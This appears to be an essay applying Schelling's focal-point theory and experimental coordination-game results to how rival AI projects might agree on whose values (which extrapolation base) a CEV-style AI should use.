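| A's circle | A's circle | A's circle | 10, 5 |
| B's circle | B's circle | B's circle | 5, 10 |
| Everyone | everyone | everyone | 8, 8 |

Generosity doesn't help here, because two projects that each defer to the other still choose different circles, as they would if each insisted on its own. They would do better to agree on either circle, since even the project that didn't get its own would get 5.

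A commenter argued that someone reasoning from self-interest would end up with a CEV of "you+everyone" who could have stopped you. This rule refers to the person applying it, but it can still lead different people to the same choice. If A and B can each stop the other, A includes B's circle for fear of B, B includes A's for the same reason, and both choose the two circles combined. If only B can stop A, A chooses both circles and B chooses only its own, so their choices differ. Even when the rule works, it leaves out everyone who is too weak to stop anybody.

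Self-referring rules are much more useful when people need to choose different things. In the experiment by Isoni and colleagues, two players saw a table with two discs and a square marking each player's base. Each player claimed one or more discs, and if both claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. When each base has a disc near it, the self-referring rule "take the disc nearer to me" leads the players to different discs. "Take the disc on my left" can also do this, because the players view the table from opposite sides, but "take the disc on my right" would work equally well, and neither rule stands out. Isoni and colleagues cite strong evidence that players coordinate much better by nearness than by left and right.

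Whether "my own circle" is a bad rule therefore depends on whether the projects have to share one outcome. One commenter in 2011 favoured a "diaspora" CEV, and asked why groups with wildly different wishes should compromise if they don't have to. If every group could have a separate part of the future, each could choose itself without interfering with the others. In the two-project table, by contrast, one base settles the outcome for everyone.

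"Everyone" is also a safer choice than either circle in this game. Suppose B is sure that A will choose either A's circle or "everyone", and thinks the probability of A's circle is p. Choosing A's circle is then worth 5p to B on average, and choosing "everyone" is worth 8(1 − p), so B should choose A's circle only if p is more than 8/13, or about 62 percent. If A faces the same two options, it should choose "everyone" when it thinks the probability that B will do so is more than 10/18, or about 56 percent. The asymmetric option therefore has to be more obvious than the symmetric one before the project it disadvantages will choose it. In a similar game that Isoni and colleagues describe, most players chose the match that paid both the same, though conflicts of interest generally make matching harder.

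The example gives both projects the same payoff from "everyone", but real projects would probably value it differently. Suppose most people want roughly what A's circle wants, so that a base of everyone is worth 9 to A and 6 to B. "Everyone" would still be a symmetric choice of population, because members of both circles would have an equal say and swapping the circles would not change who was in the base. But B would have more reason to be unhappy with it.

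### Wording that hides a difference

The description "living winners of a Nobel Prize in the sciences" doesn't refer to the person using it, so two people who follow it reach the same list, apart from disputes about which prizes count. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* called the laureates a politically neutral selection, and they are neutral in this limited respect. But if one chooser is a laureate and the other isn't, trading places changes which of them is in the base. The laureates would then be an asymmetric focal point, if they were focal at all.

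It's less clear whether the laureates' values are a symmetric option when neither chooser has won a prize. If the directors of two rival AI projects are both physicists from the same university, the option is symmetric between them, because swapping them doesn't change who the laureates are and neither has a better claim to share the laureates' outlook. If a farmer in Niger is also choosing, it probably isn't symmetric, even though none of the three has won a prize, because the physicists are likely to have more in common with the laureates. So whether an option is symmetric depends on who is choosing. For example, a Pope may be a neutral choice for two Buddhists but not for a Buddhist and a Catholic.

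"The programmers" is harder to classify. If there is only one project, everyone who uses the phrase means the same people, and choosing them plainly favours them. If there are several, each project is likely to mean its own staff, and the phrase then means "my own group". The same thing can happen within a project. One commenter suggested that an AI's creators would naturally start from themselves. Phlebas objected that a group has no interests of its own, and the commenter conceded that co-workers might each want to include a different group.

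Yudkowsky used this kind of test to argue against letting programmers decide who is wise. In a passage that the 2011 essay quotes, he argues that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into an AI's search for leaders would be "taking over the world by proxy", and he asks whether you would want programmers from al-Qaeda to do it. Phlebas wouldn't, and would rather they used all of humanity. But Phlebas didn't see this as a reason to avoid choosing a group, and was content to judge that al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humanity as a whole and that Nobel laureates would be better.

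That reply may be right about which group would produce the best future. But it fails as a way of matching other people's choices, because its rule is "pick whichever group I judge best". Phlebas follows this rule and picks Nobel laureates, but guesses that an al-Qaeda programmer following it would pick Islamic fanatics. The phrase "Nobel laureates" doesn't refer to Phlebas, but the reasoning behind the choice depends on Phlebas's own judgement. Two people could still match on laureates if both set aside their own judgement and chose the group for its prominence.

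Some of Phlebas's readers preferred a random sample of humankind. A lottery treats everyone alike until someone draws the names, so it survives the swap before the draw but not after, when some people are in the base and the rest are out. In the two-project game, the projects could both watch a coin toss and choose A's circle on heads and B's on tails. Each would get 7.5 on average, but once the coin had landed, one would get 10 and the other 5.

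Two projects that wanted to match on a random sample would also need to use the same draw. If each drew 1,000 names from eight billion, the chance of even one name appearing on both lists would be about 1 in 8,000. The projects would have followed the same procedure but ended up with different bases. This might matter little for widely shared wishes, since the percentage of a 1,000-person sample who hold a given wish is usually within about three points of the percentage in the whole population. It would matter more to small groups. A people of 8,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having any member on a given list.

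Changes to the lottery can make it less even-handed. Phlebas worried about uncontacted tribes and about forcing people to take part, and proposed letting anyone apply who wished to join. The rule would be the same for everyone, but people who had never heard of the lottery could not apply. Phlebas also suggested combining a group of distinguished people with others chosen at random, which would guarantee the distinguished people a place and give everyone else a very small chance of one.

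Even "all humans" is symmetric only if all the choosers are human. The 2011 discussion considered uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers, and Phlebas feared that a CEV of all living humans might not care about harming them. If uploads were among the choosers but excluded from the base, a living person who traded places with an upload would drop out of the base, and the upload would enter it. The same would be true of a human and an alien. A human who chooses all humans and an alien who chooses all of its own kind may both be following the rule "everyone of my species", but they pick different groups and so fail to coordinate, like the two projects that choose their own circles.

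One commenter remarked that a biologist who spends all day with chimpanzees would be disappointed to see them left out of the base. But chimpanzees aren't trying to match anyone's choice, so leaving them out doesn't make "all humans" asymmetric among the choosers. Leaving them out may still be unjust. The swap test only compares the choosers with one another, so it doesn't protect anyone who will live with the result without having chosen.

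Counting the choosers can also be hard, because they could be individuals or organisations. Suppose A's circle has 1,000 members and B's has 10, and the projects want a base that covers both. They could give each person the same weight, which gives A's circle about 99 percent of the total. Or they could give each circle half, which gives each member of B's circle as much weight as 100 members of A's. Both options apply the same rule to each project. But if a member of A's circle trades places with a member of B's, their weights stay the same under the first option, while under the second the person who joins B's circle has 100 times as much weight as before. People who call an arrangement symmetric therefore need to specify whether they are swapping individuals or organisations.

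### Schelling's case against symmetry

Schelling argued that reasonable people won't necessarily settle on a symmetric option when there is one. He made this argument in "For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory", a 1959 article that he included as an appendix to his book. He was criticizing the bargaining theories of John Nash and John Harsanyi, which assume that two rational people in identical positions will divide their gains equally. Harsanyi's reason was that a rational bargainer won't expect a rational opponent to concede more than the bargainer would in the same position.

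Schelling separates this into the claim that rational players can recognise a particular outcome as the one that fits their situation, and the claim that mathematical symmetry determines which outcome that is. He is willing to grant the first but challenges the second with an example. Two people can have $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it, and they readily agree that A will take $80 and B $20. Schelling asks what mistake B made.

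B expected A to demand $80, and A did. B knew that A expected B to accept $20, and A knew that B knew it. All of these beliefs were correct. If B had held out for $50 while A confidently expected $80, they would have reached no agreement and at least one of them would have been mistaken. Calling B irrational for accepting less than half assumes that rationality requires equal division, which makes the argument for equal division circular.

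The two players don't need a good reason to expect this split. Schelling imagines that they saw "A $80, B $20" on a blackboard, or read that two other players had divided their money that way. If each can count on the other to use the blackboard, each would do worse by ignoring it.

Schelling considers the reply that only an equal split may be distinctive enough for both people to expect it. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 in whole pennies that leave both with something, so two people thinking separately will hardly ever pick the same one by chance. Schelling agrees that they need some clue, and that symmetry is a very good one when they have no other. But his experiments had shown that people use other clues too. Since they do, he writes, there is no reason to assume in advance whether symmetry accounts for 99 percent of the coordination or 1 percent, so we have to observe people to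 find out.

Schelling's alternative is "nonsymmetry", which allows both even and uneven outcomes without assuming either. He compares perfectly symmetrical bargaining to a foot race among people who all run at the same speed. Every race ends in a tie, so only the rule for ties matters, and the runners seem to have no reason to run.

Schelling adds a turnstile that lets a player leave the room but not come back. A player who leaves first with an offer standing has made a final demand, and the other must accept it or get nothing. He then supposes that a coin toss decides who starts nearer the turnstile. The game then favors neither player in advance, but the outcome will still be lopsided. An AI project that publicly fixed its extrapolation base and gave up the power to change it would be in much the same position as the player who left first, provided the other project knew this and needed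 to match its choice.

Refusing an uneven outcome can also leave both players worse off. In the textbook *Games and Decisions*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discuss a game with two uneven equilibria, much like the two-project game without the "everyone" option. They reject both equilibria because any reason one player has for favouring one is matched by a reason the other player has for favouring the other. They write that it therefore seems inevitable that both players will lose.

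Suppose the two-project example had no "everyone" option, so that A and B could match only on A's circle or on B's. Suppose also that both projects must use the same strategy, each choosing its own circle with the same probability and the other's circle the rest of the time. For this to be an equilibrium, neither project can prefer one circle to the other, given how the other project behaves. If B chooses A's circle with probability q, A expects 10q from choosing its own circle and 5(1 − q) from choosing B's. These are equal when q is 1/3, so each project chooses its own circle two-thirds of the time and the other's one-third of the time.

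- Chance that they match on A's circle: 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9
- Chance that they match on B's circle: 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9
- Average payoff to each: 10 × 2/9 + 5 × 2/9 = 3.33

This is the only equilibrium of the smaller game that treats the projects alike. Both projects do worse in it than if they matched on either circle, where even the less favoured one would get 5. Schelling concludes that a rational player can "discipline himself to accept the lesser share if the clue points that way". When the only good outcomes are uneven, only a clue that distinguishes between the players can help them. The full two-project game is different because matching on "everyone" gives each project 8, so B would need a strong reason to expect A's circle before accepting 5.

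Elsewhere in the book, Schelling uses an example with more at stake. Two opposing commanders must each send troops to occupy ground on a map without communicating. If their claims overlap, the troops fight, which neither commander wants. A river runs across the map and is the obvious place to stop. Suppose it leaves one side with 60 percent of the ground and the other with 40. The commander with 40 percent may think this unfair, but he has to expect a fight if he sends troops past the river, because both sides can see it and each can expect the other to stop there. If the commanders traded places, the one who had 60 percent would have 40, so the river is an asymmetric focal point.

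The disadvantaged commander could propose an equal division instead, but only if the two could communicate. Otherwise, each would have to guess which equal division the other had in mind, since either a north-south line or an east-west line can cut a map in half. Schelling notes in the appendix that two claims can be worth the same and still be incompatible. Mathematics doesn't always settle what counts as an even division either. Nash and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed conflicting solutions to the bargaining problem, which Schelling took as a sign that even mathematicians may not have similar enough tastes to coordinate by them.

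Symmetry also fails to single out an extrapolation base. Exactly one of the 9,999 ways to divide $100 is equal, so everyone who looks for an equal split finds the same one. But when the choosers are living adult humans, a great many bases treat them alike, including everyone alive, all adults, everyone who has ever lived, all mammals, and nobody. Swapping any two choosers leaves each of these bases unchanged. Two people committed to being perfectly even-handed could therefore still pick different bases, and would need something other than symmetry to pick the same one.

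## How unequal stakes weaken focal points

A well-known name might help people coordinate where symmetry doesn't, and Schelling's results with unequal prizes for heads and tails suggested that it could do so even if it favoured one side. Economists mostly assumed that focal points would still work when payoffs differed slightly. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* with prizes as close as $5 and $5.10, and even that ten-cent difference made players match less often than if they had tossed coins.

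### Sears Tower and the letter X

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich ran an unpaid pilot using two Chicago skyscrapers, the world-famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. The instructions, reproduced in their *Web Appendix*, asked people to imagine playing with a randomly chosen University of Chicago student. If both went to the same building, each would get $100. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) report in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* that 90 percent chose Sears Tower.

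In a second version, matching at Sears Tower paid player 1 $100 and player 2 $101, and matching at the AT&T Building reversed the amounts. Only 61 percent of player 1s and 58 percent of player 2s chose Sears Tower. When the prizes were $100 and $110, the shares were 50 and 47 percent. A player 1 and a player 2 drawn at random would have matched 82 percent of the time with equal prizes, 52 percent with a $1 difference and 50 percent with a $10 difference.

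Students played the paid version in classrooms, choosing between the letters X and Y instead of the buildings. Each student was paired with an anonymous classmate, and the two won money only if they circled the same letter. In the unequal games, matching on X paid player 2 more, and matching on Y paid player 1 more.

| Prizes for matching | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | All choosing X | Matching rate |
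|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 48% | 47% |

With the ten-cent difference, the chance that both players choose X or both choose Y is 0.78 × 0.28 + 0.22 × 0.72, or 38 percent, so players in both roles earned about $1.90 on average. If they had all chosen X, player 1s would have earned $5 and player 2s $5.10, which is over three dollars more for each player.

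In that game, most players chose the letter that paid the other person more, so they failed to coordinate, as two AI projects would if each deferred to the other's circle. When the difference in payoffs was larger, most players in both roles chose the letter that paid them more, and they failed as two projects would if each insisted on its own circle.

These games have only two players, and matching gets harder with more players. If ten people each chose X with a probability of 76 percent, all ten would match about 6 percent of the time. If coordination requires only a clear majority, 76 percent is enough, but neither letter had a clear majority in any of the unequal games.

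### The mixed equilibrium

Two standards of comparison are tossing coins and the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other has no reason to prefer either option. The two AI projects randomised this way when they could match only on A's circle or B's.

Let L be the larger payoff and S the smaller, and let q be the probability that player 2 chooses X. Player 1 expects qS from choosing X and (1 − q)L from choosing Y. These are equal when q = L/(L + S). The same reasoning applies to player 2, so each player chooses their own favourite with probability L/(L + S) and the other option with probability S/(L + S).

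- Chance of matching on X, where player 1 gives way: LS/(L + S)²
- Chance of matching on Y, where player 2 gives way: LS/(L + S)²
- Matching rate: 2LS/(L + S)²

The rate is one half when L and S are equal and falls as they move apart.

| Prizes | 2LS/(L + S)² | Mixed equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.10 and $5 | 51 / 102.01 | 50.0% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 60 / 121 | 49.6% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 100 / 225 | 44.4% | 47% |

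The students did worst, both in absolute terms and against this standard, when their interests differed least. The mixed equilibrium also can't explain why most of them chose their partner's favourite when the prizes differed by only ten cents, since players in that equilibrium choose their own favourite more than half the time. Schelling's respondents did better: they would have matched 58 percent of the time, compared with the 48 percent the formula gives for his prizes of $3 and $2.

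The payoffs could be much more lopsided when choosing an AI's values. Suppose two projects each valued a future based on its own circle's wishes a hundred times as highly as one based on the other circle's wishes. They would choose the same future about 2 percent of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

### Giving way and holding out

Crawford and colleagues explain their results with level-k reasoning. Their level-0 player leans towards the option with their own highest payoff, and follows the label only when the payoffs are equal. Suppose a level-0 player chooses their favourite with probability p, slightly above one half. A level-1 player 1 then expects player 2 to choose X with probability p, so player 1's expected payoff is pS from X and (1 − p)L from Y. Player 1 should give way and choose X if p is greater than L/(L + S).

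This threshold is 50.5 percent for prizes of $5.10 and $5, 54.5 percent for $6 and $5, and 66.7 percent for $10 and $5. If p were 52 percent, level-1 players would give way when the prizes differ by ten cents but hold out when they differ by a dollar or more. Level-2 players expect to meet level-1 players, so they would do the opposite in each game. If most players are at level 1, most will give way in the first game and hold out in the other two, so pairs will often fail to coordinate in each game.

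The fit is imperfect because a fixed mixture of level-1 and level-2 players would match equally often in all three games, but the observed rate was lower in the first. The survey by Crawford and colleagues also points out a puzzle for team reasoning. Two people looking for a rule that would serve them both should see that only the labels can help them coordinate, and that a better chance of winning $5 is worth much more than an extra ten cents, so they should both choose X.

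Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated the X/Y games and had participants write down their reasons. They put 142 students at Mannheim and Heidelberg into teams of two, and each team played as one player. Both members proposed a letter and wrote a message to persuade the other. With equal payoffs, 137 of the 142 students proposed X, which gives a matching rate of 93 percent. With payoffs of 5 and 5.1, the matching rate fell to 49 percent, and it stayed at about that level when the difference was larger.

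Research assistants classified the messages. When payoffs were equal, 56 messages contained reasoning about the other group, and 48 of those started from the idea that X stands out. With payoffs of 5 and 5.1, only 9 of 92 such messages started from that idea, while 70 started from the assumption that people are drawn to their own higher payoff. In the game with payoffs of 5 and 10, one student proposed the letter that paid their own group less, because the other group would probably choose the letter that paid them more. The student hoped the others didn't "think as laterally as we do".

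These messages support the level-k account of where players start, but not the reversal that Crawford and colleagues used it to explain. In van Elten and Penczynski's games, a small majority held out for their own favourite at every level of inequality, including the smallest. The skyscraper pilot also didn't show most people in both roles giving way. There is good evidence that unequal payoffs reduce matching to about the level of chance, but the evidence that a tiny difference pushes it well below chance comes from a single classroom game.

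### Raising the stakes and hiding them

People choosing an AI's values would have more at stake than five dollars, so they might think harder. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested this idea on 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student chose once between slips of paper marked A and B, with 48 students in each of six versions.

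When both slips paid the same, the largest prize improved coordination. Students would have matched 75 percent of the time for £0.50, 72 percent for £5 and 96 percent for £15. When matching on A paid one player a fifth more and matching on B paid the other a fifth more, the matching rate was 50 percent whether the prizes were £0.50 and £0.60, £5 and £6, or £15 and £18. That is close to the mixed-equilibrium rate of 49.6 percent. The gap between the prizes grew from 10p to £3 along with the stakes, so the experiment can't show the effect of larger stakes with a fixed gap. Still, it doesn't support the hope that people will set their differences aside because the matter is important.

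A group left out of an extrapolation base might also see its exclusion as a loss rather than a missed gain. Poulsen and Saral (2018), in *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, found that players matched on the focal point less often when the experimenters described the payoffs as losses, especially when the stakes were high.

Conflicting interests reduce coordination less when players divide things up than when they have to name the same option. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) introduced a game in which players claim discs from a table. In some versions each player had a disc near their own base, and in others both discs were equally far from the two bases. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) summarises the share of the available money that players could expect to earn in each case.

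| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Both discs equally far |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Unlike the letter X in the classroom games, nearness still helped when one disc was worth a little more than the other. But the benefit shrank as the gap in value grew, and the two-point difference in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance.

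In all of these experiments, both players knew exactly who would gain from which outcome. Someone choosing an extrapolation base would have a view about which base suits them but only a rough idea of what suits everyone else. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni and colleagues predicted that people would coordinate better when they can't see the conflict so clearly, which seems reasonable. They gave each disc a separate value for each player, so players might want different discs or the same one, and varied what the players could see.

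The prediction failed. Players who could see only their own values coordinated no better than players who knew they were in conflict, and possibly worse. They seemed unable to ignore their own payoffs, even though these couldn't help them guess what the other player would do. Nearness helped more when neither player knew which disc was worth more to whom, but less than when both knew there was no conflict. So ignorance of other people's interests is unlikely to make a focal point work as well as it does when there is no conflict.

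Unequal payoffs seem to hinder coordination less than conflicting preferences do. In *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a couple must meet at one of two pizza restaurants without communicating. The wife will enjoy the meal more than her husband wherever they meet, but neither has a reason to prefer one restaurant. Players reached agreement more often in games like this than in battles of the sexes, where each player prefers a different outcome. This held even when one player stood to get 17 and the other 4, though players agreed less often than when the payoffs were equal. If every plausible extrapolation base favoured the same people, the others might dislike every base and still manage to choose the same one.

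### What helps players match despite a conflict

Making the focal point more obvious can restore some of the coordination lost to unequal stakes. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022) showed players a pie with one red slice and the rest white, and paid them if they chose the same slice. The red slice favoured player 1, and one white slice favoured player 2. Any other white slices paid the same as the red one. The researchers gave different groups of students pies with two, three, seven or eleven slices, expecting red to stand out more among ten white slices than beside one.

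With equal payoffs, the matching rate rose from 58 percent for the two-slice pie to 85 percent for the eleven-slice pie. In the four games with a conflict of interest, it was about 50 percent with two slices. With eleven slices, it reached 61 percent when the payoffs were 10.1 and 10, and 57 percent when they were 15 and 6. Even at its best under conflict, the red slice worked about as well as it had with two slices and no conflict.

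The researchers then showed all four pies to another 98 students, without giving them feedback on their choices. In the conflict games with two slices, between 66 and 85 percent of these students chose red, compared with about 54 percent of those who had seen only two-slice pies. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that the students noticed how useful the red slice was in the larger pies and applied the idea to the smaller ones. If so, people could use easier problems to learn to rely on focal points before they face a hard one.

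Singling out a player can be more effective than singling out an option. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and three co-authors, in which matching paid one player 600 points and the other 200. Players reached player 1's favourite outcome 19 percent of the time, which is what the mixed equilibrium gives (3/4 × 1/4). When player 1 chose first, without player 2 seeing the choice, the figure rose to 62 percent. It rose to 96 percent when player 1 could send a non-binding message about which option they would choose. An AI project that everyone knew had started first might gain a similar advantage, even if nobody could see which base it had chosen.

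Most of the players in these experiments were students choosing alone, whereas a company's board or a government would probably choose an AI's values as a group. In an experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, pairs of people acting as one player chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were close. Students may still find it easier to coordinate than most people, because two people at the same university share a language and much of their schooling. If a ten-cent difference in payoffs can stop them from coordinating on a label, the label is unlikely to work better among strangers worldwide with more to disagree about.

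### Focal points in the payoffs

X, Sears Tower and the red slice are label-based focal points, which stand out because of how people describe the options or the players. A payoff-based focal point stands out because of how it distributes the payoffs, for example by giving everyone the same amount or producing the largest total. "Nobel laureates" is label-based. "Everyone alive, with equal weight" is also a familiar phrase, but it stands out mainly because of what it gives each person.

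Payoff-based focal points can still work when players' interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues describe two games by Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Robert Sugden in which players chose among three options with no distinctive labels. In one, the options paid the two players 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. Sixty-nine percent chose the equal option, although matching on it paid neither player more than matching on either of the others. In the other game, the third option paid 9 and 8, and only 5.6 percent chose it. It was still the odd one out, but it was unequal and gave the second player less than either alternative. The first result gives some hope that two AI projects could coordinate on "everyone", so long as neither would be worse off with it than with the other's circle.

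Equal division is also popular in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to share a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Average offers are typically 40 to 50 percent of the sum, half is often the most common offer, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. Expectations may explain part of this, but people may also dislike inequality, feel guilty about taking more, or follow a social norm. Isoni and colleagues therefore consider labels a better test of focal points, because hardly anyone prefers a label such as the letter X for its own sake.

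Players in most of these experiments couldn't negotiate. Schelling argued that the same clues would work when people can talk, because bargaining before a deadline always ends with a moment when it is too late to reply. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014), two players had 90 seconds to claim discs and could watch each other's claims change. They rarely left discs unclaimed, and they made their shares as equal as they could. The discs' positions affected who got the larger share only when the players could do this in more than one way. These clues therefore mattered much less than Schelling had expected. However, the players could exchange only proposals, while people choosing an AI's values could presumably exchange arguments too.

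Even people who want an equal division may disagree about what to divide equally. The economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues studied this with binary lottery games, in which two people bargain over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes can differ. If they don't agree in time, neither gets anything.

Suppose Ann's prize is $20 and Bob's is $5. If they take 50 tickets each, they have equal chances of winning, but Ann gets $10 on average and Bob gets $2.50. If Ann takes 20 tickets and Bob takes 80, each gets $4 on average. Roth and Michael Malouf found in 1979 that players often agreed on 50 tickets each when they knew only their own prizes, and often equalised their expected money when they knew both. In a 1981 experiment, players knew the prizes in chips but not what the chips were worth in money, and they tended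 to equalise their expected chips. A year later Roth and Keith Murnighan varied who knew what. Players tended to equalise their expected money if the one with the smaller prize knew both prizes, and to take 50 tickets each if that player didn't.

Basing an AI's values on everyone alive has the same ambiguity. It can give each person equal weight, just as 50 tickets each gives equal chances, and still give some people much more of what they want than others. In the earlier example, where "everyone" was worth 9 to project A and 6 to project B, B might accept equal weight as fair until it learned how much A gained from it.

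Equality also competes with the idea that people should get back what they put in. In a 1992 card game by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, two players were each dealt four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. Only the four aces together were worth anything, and they were worth £10. Each player wrote down how much of the £10 they wanted, and both got what they asked for if their demands totalled £10 or less. A player with three aces and a player with one needed each other equally, so holding more aces gave no extra power.

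Among players with two aces, 95 percent demanded £5. With one ace, 48 percent demanded £5 and 33 percent demanded £2.50, the share proportional to their aces. With three aces, 52 percent demanded £5, 24 percent demanded £6, and only 12 percent demanded the proportional £7.50. Demanding £7.50 was a mistake because it would have earned nothing against the many one-ace players who demanded £5. The builders of an AI could make the same mistake if they expected others to accept a division based on how much each had contributed.

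## Whether choosing an AI's values is a coordination game

Strangers looking for each other in New York should go wherever stands out, because they succeed only if they match. It is less obvious that people choosing an AI's values are in the same position. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. Several parties must all accept one choice of values.
2. Each of them would prefer any likely choice to no agreement at all.
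3. They can't settle the matter by talking.
4. One option stands out to all of them, and they all know it.

If all four are true, each party should choose the option that stands out, provided it also expects the others to act on it.

### Who has to accept the choice

An AI project might be able to choose an extrapolation base without anyone's agreement, whereas neither stranger in New York can bring about the meeting alone. When Phlebas wrote that the programmers would be too arbitrary a group to win enough support, one reader answered that the only support they needed was stealth. Others suggested speed, force and luck. Someone who seems to have been working on such a project replied that they and a colleague would refuse to go along with it, and that the investors Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel probably wouldn't fund it. This person wrote that a selfish project could still exist, but without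 the real project's people or money.

The first premise is therefore true only of people who can withhold something the project needs. If there are few of them, they can probably meet and talk, which makes the third premise doubtful. If there are millions, talking is harder, but the same option is also less likely to stand out to all of them.

If nobody has to match anyone else's choice, it's unclear why an option's prominence should count in its favour. Phlebas first answered this objection by saying that people would pick Nobel laureates if someone turned the problem into a coordination game. The objector asked why that was a reason to pick them when nobody had turned it into one, which led Phlebas to apologise for borrowing the term "Schelling point".

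Phlebas answered that a prominent group seems less arbitrary. Another group might be more suitable, but most people would see no reason to choose it, and its supporters would get stuck trying to justify it. The objector agreed that an easily justified choice has an advantage, and that simplicity is slight evidence that a solution is right. But Phlebas had already listed other criteria, including safety and fairness. The objector preferred analysing those to using a poor proxy for them, at least until further analysis was no longer worth the effort.

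The objector is right if the question is which base would lead to the best future, since the laureates' fame doesn't make their wishes any safer to act on. But Phlebas was thinking of a project that needs supporters, and Schelling's account of bargaining gives that answer some support. Schelling observed that negotiators need a recognisable place to stop. Someone who has been demanding 60 percent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there by asking "If not here, where?", but if they retreat to 49 the other side will expect them to keep conceding.

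A project that started from everyone alive could defend its base in the same way. If it left out violent criminals, others would propose their own exclusions, and it would have no obvious place to stop. *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* makes a similar point about AI regulation. People can rally around "shut it all down", but "shut it all down if we see evidence of deception and power-seeking" leaves open details that those spreading the idea can adjust to suit themselves. Even the first option to come to mind can leave a lot to argue about. "Nobel laureates" leaves a detail open, since Phlebas hadn't decided whether to count the Peace Prize.

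### What happens without an agreement

Schelling thought that most bargaining has a range of outcomes that each side prefers to no agreement. In the earlier game with two projects and three populations, failing to match yielded nothing, so even the 5 that B got from A's circle was in this range.

Suppose instead that the projects could postpone their launches, and that waiting was worth 6 to each. Each would then refuse the other's circle, and "Everyone", at 8 each, would be the only match that both preferred to waiting. A project therefore has less reason to accept a focal point that favours its rival when it can tolerate delay.

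Some people may also fear a bad agreement more than no agreement. One participant in the 2011 discussion worried that a CEV of all humanity might produce an outcome that the economist Robin Hanson would find desirable but the participant would consider worse than extinction. They would still have chosen that CEV over certain extinction, so the second premise held for them, but only because the alternative was so bad.

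### When a project can act alone

Projects that choose different bases might also get more than nothing, because each can implement its own. Suppose each project chooses between everyone and its own circle, with these invented payoffs.

| | B: everyone | B: B's circle |
|---|---|---|
| A: everyone | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A: A's circle | 10, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each project does better by favouring its own circle whatever the other does, so each ends up with 4 when both could have had 8.

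Making "everyone" more prominent doesn't help. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will include everyone.

- A's circle is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p to A.
- Everyone is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p to A.
- A gains 1 + p by favouring its own circle.

The gain from favouring A's own circle rises from 1 to 2 as A becomes more confident that B will include everyone. In a coordination game, that confidence would give A a reason to include everyone too, but here it makes favouring A's circle more tempting.

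The same difficulty came up in another online discussion of CEV. One person argued that everyone would prefer an AI to start from themselves, their friends and the people they trust, so a larger base is a compromise. Another replied that a small, secret project has no need to compromise, especially with the rivals it is racing. But the rivals can reason the same way, so someone proposed changing the payoffs through agreements and surveillance. A sceptic answered that the surveillance would have to catch even the most powerful governments doing something that might eventually take only a few programmers in a few rooms.

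Leading AI projects now need large data centres, which are harder to hide than a few programmers. But inspectors who found one would still have to determine which base the project was using, and that could be a small part of its software.

A gains at most 2 by favouring its own circle, so enforcement would need to impose an expected penalty of more than 2 to make including everyone A's better choice whatever B did. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of catching A, the penalty would have to be more than 20, twice the highest payoff in the game. With a penalty that large, neither project would need a focal point to decide what to do, though they might still need one to agree on which rule the inspectors should enforce.

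### Repeated choices

Abram Demski argues in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020) that most situations that look like prisoner's dilemmas are problems of choosing among equilibria. People usually meet again, have reputations to protect, can sign contracts, or know a lot about how the others think. Any of these can make it worthwhile to cooperate with someone who is also cooperating. The situation then resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and each should go after the stag only if the other will.

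To see how repetition does this, suppose the two projects play the game above repeatedly, with a 50 percent chance of another round after each one, so that they play two rounds on average. Each project can favour its own circle in every round, or it can play a grim trigger strategy, which means including everyone until the other project fails to, and favouring its own circle from then on. The table gives their expected totals.

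| | B: grim trigger | B: always B's circle |
|---|---|---|
| A: grim trigger | 16, 16 | 7, 14 |
| A: always A's circle | 14, 7 | 8, 8 |

If B uses the trigger, A gets 16 by using it too. If A favours its own circle instead, it gets 10 in the first round and 4 in each later one, for an expected total of 14. But if B always favours its own circle, A does better by doing the same. There are now two equilibria, and A should use the trigger if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will use it. A focal point can help here by giving each project a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

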